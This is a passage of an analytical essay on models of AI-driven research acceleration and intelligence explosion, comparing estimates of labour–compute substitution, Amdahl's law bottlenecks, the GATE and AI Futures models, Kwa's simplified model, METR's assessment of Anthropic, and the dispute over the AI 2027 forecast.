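Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the cost of renting chips. Computing power got much cheaper, and the companies increased their use of it more than proportionally. This gives a σ of 2.58, so computing power and labour look like strong substitutes.

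But the experiments that researchers need may get bigger as the leading models do. In their other version, Whitfill and Wu measure computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as expected if extra staff could not replace experiments. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

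The same records thus support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how one counts computing power. Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ. It changed σ drastically, which favours counting experiments, but the data for that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the calculation was meant to find out how companies vary that number.

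The true ratio could be quite different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. An error in the ratio cancels out of the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the ratio over the decade would distort both results.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate for the experiment version stays close to zero or below in their robustness checks, but their other estimate is less secure. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless report that the checks gave similar answers throughout.

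More years of the same data might not settle the question, because wages, chips and training runs have all followed smooth trends. The data would also describe companies whose computing power was growing rapidly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for methods that work well in small training runs.

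An experiment would be more informative. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. Cunningham and colleagues propose the even cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Amdahl's law

Work that AI cannot do is a bottleneck of the same kind. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 90 of them go on tasks that AI can take over. If AI does those tasks instantly, the project still takes ten days. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

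1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating 90% of the work speeds it up at most tenfold, and automating 99% speeds it up at most a hundredfold. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, going from 90% to 99% automation less than doubles the pace.

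Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers can often change the mix, for example by choosing projects that need a lot of programming once programming is nearly free. Tadepalli's formula allows for this through the parameter σ. When σ is zero, the formula gives Amdahl's limit, but at his central value of 0.61, automating 90% of tasks could multiply research output by up to about 370.

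Even a tenfold limit on research speedup allows a burst of progress. Suppose research speeds up tenfold overnight and then speeds up no further. With Chan and colleagues' β of about 1, each doubling of software quality then takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 0.45 months instead of 4.5, software improves sixteenfold in under seven months, but the next doubling takes more than seven months.

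The limit also rises if AI keeps taking over more of the work, from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speed-up at a given level of automation, but whether it prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the remaining human share shrinks. Other limits on dividing up work may only delay an explosion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats limits on parallel research as a possible cause of delay.

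### Multiplying around the loop

Whitfill and Wu had to choose a formula for combining labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues try to do without one. They describe each link in the feedback loop by an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another) and multiply the elasticities to get the loop's strength.

For example, if 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.6%, the loop turns each 1% gain in algorithms into 0.3% faster progress. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones. If that effect adds 0.5%, the total is 0.8%. With all outside inputs held fixed, acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1%.

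To use the available data, they rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

For the return to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each tripling of training computing power has added about seven points. Assuming that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent computing power, this effect is 6.5. For the product of all three numbers to exceed 1, the remaining number must be above 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of 15% more research per index point. They derive 9% from Anthropic's staff survey, which gives a product of about 0.6.

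They have almost no direct evidence for that middle number, and the estimate of the return to research may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Unless algorithms are now improving faster too, the return is below 1, and the middle number has to be higher than 15%.

In this framework, a bottleneck weakens a link as the loop proceeds. Suppose training depends on two algorithms that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that algorithm comes to need almost no computing power, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress can accelerate at first but stop accelerating once the other algorithm uses nearly all the computing power.

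A shortage of data could also weaken the loop, but how much data matters is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. Without published figures on what laboratories spend on data, a modeller can show that a shortage could stop the loop but has little basis for estimating when.

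### Chips and investment

The omitted factors discussed so far make an explosion less likely, but the software model also leaves out other feedback loops that make one more likely. AI can help design better chips, and income from AI can pay for more of them.

Two loops that fade separately can explode together. Let X be the quality of software and Y the quality of chips, and suppose

dX/dt = X^0.8 Y^0.3

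dY/dt = Y^0.8 X^0.3

If chips stay the same, software improves at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power 0.8, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If chips and software start at the same level and improve together, the exponent for each is 1.1, and the doublings get shorter. Weakening the cross-links between them from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the combined exponent to 0.9, and the doublings would again get longer.

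Davidson and colleagues' network model generalises this to many research sectors, in which progress and automation in one make research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of loop together outweigh diminishing returns. Mathematically, the modeller lists how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of every other one, and checks whether the overall strength of the network, called the dominant eigenvalue, is above 1. (In the example above it is 1.1.)

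In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, automation outside software research covers only 5% of tasks, so even a small amount of it can have a large effect. Davidson and colleagues present the condition for explosive growth as their main result and call the simulation simple. The condition holds for any strengths one puts in, which makes it more robust than the six-year figure, which depends on the strengths they chose.

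*Three types of intelligence explosion* separates software, chip technology and chip production, and argues that the hardware loops could still drive an explosion if the software loop stalls, though it would start more gradually. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgements, based on qualitative arguments rather than a fitted model. If they are roughly right, including the hardware loops raises the chance of an eventual acceleration but not of a sudden one.

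### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI moves through the whole economy. It has three parts. One turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, another turns effective compute into the share of work that AI can do, and a third turns that automation into economic output, some of which pays for more AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, thought it handled the step from AI income to new chip factories better than earlier takeoff models.

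In its announcement, Epoch AI reported model results in which investment in computing power could exceed a tenth of world output, about fifty times its level at the time, and economic growth could run at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlighted the default scenario's forecast of 23% world growth in 2027. Under the default settings, 20% of simulated world output also goes into AI immediately, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

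That sudden investment shows how added detail can bring in new distortions. To include investment, the modellers had to specify who invests, and they chose a single planner who acts for everyone and, in the basic version, foresees the future perfectly. Real investors compete, make mistakes and wait for evidence. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain, which can reduce early investment, but the model still has no rival companies, prices or wages.

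*GATE* also omits AI's effect on research outside AI. *GATE* explains that including this effect would, for many settings, make growth tend towards infinity, which its solution method cannot easily handle. It expects the omission to make its growth estimates too low. Leaving out data and assuming that software can replace workers in physical jobs without robots probably both make automation come too early. These errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows their net effect. The model also cannot test whether AI could eventually do all work, because it assumes that enough computing power and innovation will make any task automatable.

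Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of how AI and the economy might interact rather than as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe the model as a bridge between economists, some of whom expect AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, and people who think growth above 30% a year is plausible. In another review, the economist Ben Golub called it "a starting point to argue about". It works well as one because someone who rejects a result can look for the assumption responsible. That assumption may be hard to find, since the model has more than forty parameters and extensions that can make the simulation unstable, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*

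### The case that friction wins

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects self-improvement to continue without a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that each round will lose some of its gains to friction, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

One source of friction is that AI is best at improving a single score. Lambert thinks leading researchers have the harder job of making many ideas work together in one system without harming its other abilities. As a doctoral student, he saw great excitement about software that would design AI models automatically, but the software never changed his job. He also doubts that laboratories can make good use of huge numbers of AI agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Agents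 built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.

A METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe provides evidence for the point about numbers. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

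Lambert's argument requires friction that gets worse as the workforce grows, because a fixed loss at every round would only delay the explosion. He says that loss and repetition increase with the number of agents, but he does not estimate how fast, and the exponent λ already allows for some duplicated work. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt high values of λ, but it does not show that λ is below β.

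In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that impressive benchmark scores bring much smaller gains in real research. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

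Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the product of 0.6 above, though his chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. Different estimates of how much AI has helped so far could explain the entire gap. If the other two numbers in the product stay the same, Naam's range implies that research became 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 index points for which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains came over the same 16 points, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

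Surveys are a poor way to choose between these figures. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

### The reply

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the loop is probably too weak at present, but they expect it to strengthen. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years can therefore understate the next model's effect, and even a correct measurement of today's loop would not show that it will stay below the threshold.

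Some evidence also counts against Lambert's view that research judgement will remain a human strength. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing well between options is only part of research, but it is closer than lowering a test score to what Lambert means by intuition.

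Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, estimating that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

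If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up progress considerably. This doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, and even a weak feedback loop speeds up progress while its inputs grow. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is undecided about an intelligence explosion and unsure how much the question matters in practice. Even without one, he expects ordinary progress to make the AI of 2040 look godlike.

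### When a detail earns its place

One model could include all of these factors, but most would make it harder to understand without making its answer more reliable. A factor is worth including if it could reverse the conclusion and there is evidence to set its value. Disputes inside companies over who gets the chips fail the first condition, since Lambert himself thinks they have only a minor effect on the pace. A shortage of data could reverse the conclusion, but modellers would have to guess at a precise value for it.

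The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the hardest case because it can reverse the conclusion and the evidence about it conflicts. A model without computing power gives the same condition for an explosion as one in which σ is above 1, so leaving σ out amounts to assuming the answer most favourable to an explosion. It is better to give both results. If r is above 1, software progress explodes when σ is above 1 and gets a limited boost when σ is below 1. This takes one extra parameter and makes clear that measuring σ would settle the disagreement.

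Whether a detail can reverse the conclusion also depends on the question being asked. A fixed loss of half the research effort does not change whether an explosion is possible. But it could delay the explosion from two years away to four, which would give a government that needs three years to prepare enough time.

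## Large simulations compared with small ones

Much of the detail in the AI Futures Model is hard to justify by that test, because the model has 33 parameters and its builders have data for only some of them. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released the model in December 2025. The group admits that the remaining parameters are intuitive guesses, but argues that a model at least lets readers see and change the guesses. Two months later, Thomas Kwa cut the model down to eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and got similar dates. Either the other 25 parameters add very little, or the two models give similar dates for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

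### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The model's first stage covers coding. It extends METR's time-horizon trend to the length that the modellers think an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model also adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's own help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

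The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that matches the taste of the best human researchers and makes the human research staff unnecessary. In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it nears the limits of intelligence.

The speed of the third stage depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, it doesn't, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But the modellers also run many simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of these.

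Kwa found that a single parameter in the first stage could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Suppose AI can finish one-hour tasks, an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching a working year requires eleven doublings, which take 44 months if all are equally long, 27 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and 74 months if each takes 10% more. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

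### Kwa's two equations

Kwa's model drops the time horizon and describes the rest with two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

The first is a version of the idea-production equation. S is the efficiency of software, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. But the exponent α is small. At 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. The exponent ζ represents the returns to computing power, and β represents the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

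The second equation converts effective compute, CS, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. To take automation from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold in the middle of Kwa's range for v, and 4.5-fold or 67-fold at the ends.

Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, that software was then improving fivefold a year, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. These figures are "basically educated guesses", partly taken from other forecasters' models. The exercise took about 15 hours.

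The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The table lists the changes.

| AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| More work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others | It cannot, as in Amdahl's law | Later |
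| AI can eventually do all coding | AI's share approaches 100% but never reaches it | Later |
| Time horizons can grow faster than exponentially | No such growth | Later |
| Research taste improves separately | No separate research taste | Later |
| Time horizons determine software efficiency | Software efficiency is a direct input | Unclear |
| Automated tasks can still hold up research for a while | They never do | Probably earlier |
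| Labour and computing power are slight complements | The elasticity of substitution is 1 | Earlier |

Kwa lists only the last of these as making the date earlier. But assuming that automated tasks never hold up research should have the same effect, since it removes a possible source of delay.

Self-improvement has surprisingly little to do with the 2032 date. Once AI can do nearly all the research, and if computing power and staff stay fixed, the two equations reduce to the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with

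p = 1 + αv − β

In Kwa's ranges, p is at most 0.93, so software progress can't keep accelerating unless computing power or staff keeps growing. With every parameter at the middle of its range, automation reaches 99% at about the end of 2032. If automation didn't help research, that date would be less than a year later. The forecast comes mostly from extending the trends in software and computing power, so two models can both give 2032 even if their assumptions about the feedback loop are completely different.

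### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Model replaced a simpler model its builders had made for AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, the old model put the arrival of an AI slightly stronger than an Automated Coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031.

| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
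| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of this delay came from new data, which showed time horizons rising more slowly than the old settings implied. The largest share came partly from adding diminishing returns to research, which the old model's builders had unknowingly left out. If time horizons grow exponentially in the old model, the total delay is a little over three years instead of five. The old model's spread of dates did not fully account for the uncertainty, because it left out the main reason the forecast later changed.

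During 2026 the forecast dates became earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This lower requirement is a judgement about what the data mean, and it shortens the distance to the target by more than one and a half doublings.

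| | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August the modellers had come to share something like Kwa's complaint about time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

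They also offer a three-parameter version of the uplift method, in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The calculation is easy to check and change. Kokotajlo's rough lower limit for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Using these figures instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2030 and autumn 2027, respectively.

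The August version of the large model also simulates the training run a company needs before it can use a new algorithm. This makes a very fast takeoff less likely, for the reason Ord gives about generation time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far about how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying how released and unreleased models scored. The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

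The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR settled on about twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders cannot check the guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

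The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week in response to the report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a 90% increase to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive settings of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

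| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

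The earliest date comes from the largest model, and it is the one I would expect readers to misread most easily.

The model had given the observed speed-up a chance of under 4%. Filtering keeps that model's structure but only its most extreme simulations. That makes sense if the model was right and something unlikely happened. But if METR's figure is too high, or the model's structure is wrong, the remaining simulations may match November's number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say the model was wrong, but could not reach a firm conclusion about why.

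In Kwa's small model, with α at 0.2, AI has to multiply research labour 32-fold to double the pace of software progress, which means automating 97% of research. At the middle settings, the model reaches that level of automation in early 2031. The large and small models' forecasts agreed in February, but if METR is right, both were far too slow by November.

Whether METR is right about the cause depends on another small model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress through software alone requires finding software improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about tenfold, close to the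 twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, rejects the twelvefold figure. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not compute for experiments. If compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. This is a serious alternative to METR's 80%, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would have reason to give them more chips.

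The report is also stronger evidence about when AI will take over research than about what happens next. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026), where he shifts his view strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents any gain from extra labour, but such a shortage could still take effect later.

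### What agreement between models proves

Forecasters often treat agreement between methods as evidence. In August, all three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar answers, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The reasoning goes back to Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He later explained that each model combines a common core with its own simplifying assumptions. If the core gives the same result with every admissible set of simplifying assumptions, the result follows from the core.

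Weisberg turned this into a procedure. Researchers look for a result that several models share, find the structure that produces it in all of them, and state what that structure represents in the world. They then test how far the models can change before the result fails. His main example is a theorem about predators and prey. In the standard equations, the average number of prey depends on how quickly predators die, and the average number of predators depends on how quickly prey multiply. A poison that kills both therefore leaves more prey and fewer predators. The result survives when modellers add a limit on the number of prey, so it doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption that prey can multiply without limit.

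The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected to robustness analysis in 2011 on the grounds that modellers almost never vary all their false assumptions. A group of models usually shares several of them, any of which could be producing the common result. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis can suggest which mechanism to investigate but can't confirm that it operates in the world.

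Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied that robustness analysis was never meant to provide evidence for the mechanism that the models share. They distinguish assumptions about the mechanism from those that modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. Varying the second kind shows whether a result depends on these simplifications. Evidence for the mechanism has to come from elsewhere, so the argument isn't weakened if all the models share it.

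The reply is right about what robustness analysis can do, and it concedes most of what matters to a forecaster. The three methods used in August all fed the same simulation, with the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same few people chose the parameters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement between the methods showed that the choice between time horizons, uplift and revenue made little difference to the date. It did not rule out an error in the parts they shared, and the modellers found such an error three months later.

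The forecasts for 2027 have a similar weakness. Their mathematics differs, but they rely heavily on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reports and METR's interpretation of them. If those overstate AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. Tadepalli identifies another shared assumption, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything. Sceptics doubt this because AI may need data from other fields that research alone can't supply, and METR's report has no evidence on this.

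### Kwa's claim about any reasonable model

Kwa thinks that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Several models with different structures support this. Davidson's earlier takeoff model originally gave 2040 for human-level general AI, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, with its median settings, gives 2034.

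Kwa's own tests, though limited, are also reassuring. Raising β to 0.9, close to the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034. Slower automation pushes the date past 2036 only if effective compute must grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

These tests change the numbers in the equations but not their form. Kwa uses a logistic curve, on which each tenfold rise in effective compute eventually removes the same fraction of the work still left to people. At the middle settings, AI can do 90% of research early in 2029 and 99% at about the end of 2032. If the last tasks are harder than the curve implies, so that going from 90% to 99% takes twice as many doublings of effective compute, the 99% date moves to about the end of 2037. Such a curve would match Kwa's up to 90% automation, so the two couldn't be distinguished using today's data. This model isn't unreasonable,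 and under it the claim fails without any wall or deliberate slowdown.

The exceptions are also broad. Kwa uses "a wall" to mean something like slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2030, no new architectures, and nothing else useful for laboratories to spend money on. Most people who expect later dates expect some of these. With the exceptions included, the claim is that superhuman researchers will arrive by 2036 if recent trends continue. Robustness analysis can support a conditional claim like this, but the models take the likelihood that the trends continue as an input.

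### Conservative models as bounds

Kwa also argues that the small model is deliberately conservative, which is a better argument for its result than agreement between the models. It excludes full automation, faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and substitution between tasks, all of which would bring the date forward. If AI research is almost entirely automated by the early 2030s even without them, a critic can't dismiss the result by rejecting those assumptions. The result then works as an upper bound on the date.

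The method also works in the other direction. To show that software alone won't cause an explosion, a modeller should assume that computing power never limits research. If the returns to software research, r, are below 1 even then, adding the limit can only strengthen the conclusion.

A bound fails if some of the simplifications bias the result in the wrong direction, and at least one of Kwa's does. The AI Futures Model puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at about 0.87, and Kwa rounds this up to 1. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, too little to matter much. This is mostly right. With the middle value for labour's weight, the rounding exaggerates the gain in research output by 7% when labour rises tenfold and by 28% when it rises a hundredfold. A bigger problem is that Kwa's model has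 no separate limit on data. Lifland made his own forecast later than the AI Futures Model's partly because of data shortages.

A model gives a conservative date only if its parameters are conservative as well as its structure, and Kwa's parameters are central guesses. The median of 2032 is therefore a central estimate from a cautious set of equations, and half of the simulations give a later date. Setting every parameter to the slow end of its range pushes 99% automation into the second half of the 2040s. That combination is very unlikely, but a government that wanted a date by which automation would almost certainly have arrived, if the trends in computing power held, would have to look towards the late end of the range.

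## The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast and its precision

The AI Futures Project's first model had a much harsher critic than Kwa. The model came out in April 2025 with AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. In June the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code behind the dates and called it "pretty bad". The argument that followed was partly about bugs and partly about whether running guesses through a simulation makes them any more reliable.

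### The April 2025 model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total would run 30 copies for every human engineer.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extrapolates the growth in METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could finish 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years at that success rate, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. They estimated the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would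 take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The model then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortened the timeline to account for AI's growing help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, although their required horizons differed by a factor of 80.

They preferred the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds the months needed to get from there to real work in a laboratory, for example by learning to handle huge codebases. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027. Forecasters at the firm FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032. They allowed 11 months for complex codebases, while the other two had allowed three, and 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, while Lifland had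 allowed six. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* endorses the method over "vibe-based forecasts", but the difference in dates came from the forecasters' guesses about the gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance and tend to discover more once AI has crossed the first set.

### Fifteen nanoseconds

The critique concentrates on the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less time, infinitely many doublings take

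T + T(1−α) + T(1−α)² + ... = T/α

With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the total is 45 months. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds and one that starts at 15 minutes both reach any level within 45 months. The table shows how long each takes to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, counting 2,000 working hours per year and excluding AI's help with research.

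| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 years | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20 years | 45 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds only eight months in the right-hand column. A Reddit user tried this in the published simulation, which mixes the different curves. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most common date was still mid-2026.

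*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's full answer, argues against changing the starting horizon on its own. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon belongs much further back on the same curve, where doublings are slow. If the curve is run backwards from 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

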